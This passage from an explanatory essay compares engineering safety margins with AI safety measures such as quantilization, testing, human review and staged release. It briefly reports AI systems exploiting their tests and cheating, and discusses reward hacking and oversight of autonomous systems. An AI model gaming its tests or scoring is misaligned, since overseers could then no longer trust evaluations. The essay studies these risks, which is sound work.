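Σ_top (p(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) Σ_top p(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_all p(a)h(a) = H/q

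The inequality holds because including the other actions can't lower the sum.

Suppose a careful person is equally likely to choose any of a million plans, exactly one of which is disastrous. The probability of disaster is one in a million. With q = 1%, the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 best-scoring plans. If the disastrous plan is among them, its probability rises to one in 10,000, the most the bound allows. A maximizer always takes the best-scoring plan, so if that plan is the disastrous one, disaster is certain.

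The quantilizer never uses h(a), so the bound also covers harms that nobody has written down. Suppose that one in 1,000 designs by experienced engineers has no rust allowance, and that these designs are among the lightest. A quantilizer with q = 10% would still choose one at most 1% of the time, whereas an optimizer that minimizes weight alone would always leave the allowance out. A buffer on the stress limit doesn't protect the rust allowance, and a set of possible rewards protects it only if at least one of them accounts for rust.

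*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that quantilizing gives the highest expected score if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under a trusted distribution. At q = 1, the system imitates that distribution. According to the post, Taylor's assumptions are unrealistic for a fully autonomous system, whose actions could have complex and enormous later effects. The assumptions may suit tasks that only require doing slightly better than a person.

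This restriction to modest improvements is serious. Choosing from the top 1% is roughly like taking the best of 100 ordinary attempts. To find a plan that a person would think of once in ten billion attempts, q would have to be about one in ten billion. If the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the bound is then far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, since 100 choices with a risk of one in 10,000 each could add up to a risk of 1%. The guarantee also requires a trusted distribution with a low H, which developers may find hard to establish for rare disasters.

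### Where the comparison with engineering holds

Safety margins are easiest to set when people can name the quantity that needs them, such as stress, which engineers measure in megapascals. Adding metal also often protects against several dangers at once, since a thicker bar carries more load and takes longer to rust through. AI systems may have no single margin that does this, because a chatbot that insults people less is not necessarily better at keeping their secrets.

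Some AI hazards are simple to measure, such as the money a system may spend, the number of files it may change or the speed of a robot. Halving a spending limit adds margin against every misuse of that money, including those nobody foresaw. Engineers have also missed important quantities, as the fatigue cracks in the Comet airliner showed. The comparison with engineering margins works fairly well for a system with a few measurable powers, but poorly for one that could do harm in many unrelated ways.

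Engineers can also break test pieces, as Boeing did with the 777's wing. AI developers have one advantage here, because copies of a model are identical, whereas the next airframe may be weaker than the one tested. Developers can also let thousands of copies fail in a simulation at little expense. But it is hard to make the test resemble real use, and an AI system, unlike a wing, can exploit its test, as GPT-5.6 did with METR's. Rare failures are also hard to rule out, since a developer needs about three million independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million.

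People who want a harmful answer from an AI may keep rephrasing a request until they get one, whereas loads on a structure do not adapt to its design. Chittepu and colleagues warn that such changes in requests can weaken their guarantee. The AI system can add to the problem if its training rewards it for finding gaps in the scoring. A margin that assumes random, independent errors, such as the ellipsoidal one for the antenna, is then no longer justified.

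Engineers can guard against an opponent with worst-case design. A truss that can bear every load in a set will hold whether chance or an opponent picks the load from that set. But an opponent has an incentive to look for loads outside the set, so developers would have to keep revising it, as IIHS did with its crash tests.

An engineer normally reviews a design before anyone builds it, and can see a one-node hinge on the screen. A trained policy has no such drawing to check, and an autonomous system may take thousands of actions before anybody looks. Developers can restore some review by requiring a person to approve costly or irreversible actions. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, o3 cheated much less when it had a formal way to ask a person for help. But reviewers catch only what they can recognize, and nobody could see the weakness on the Subaru Forester's passenger side. A plan much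 cleverer than any its reviewer could have made may be equally hard to judge.

Finally, engineers have learned from failures and corrected the next design, but Yudkowsky's scenarios allow no second attempt. The strongest reply is that developers don't have to give a system great power all at once. They can release it to a few users with limited permissions, let outside testers try to make it fail, as IIHS does with cars, and extend its powers only after fixing the faults they find. Early failures then stay small. Staged release also helps with the other differences, because developers can observe real use and see how users adapt while mistakes still do little harm.

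This works if failures at one stage resemble those at the next. Testing Stroud's composite panel at its design temperature would not have revealed that it was weak at slightly higher temperatures. An AI system that gains new abilities between stages may also fail in ways that earlier tests could not reveal. Developers can reduce this risk by extending a system's abilities and permissions in small steps. But if a single failure at the next stage could be irreversible, they would have to choose the margin before seeing the kind of failure it was meant to prevent.
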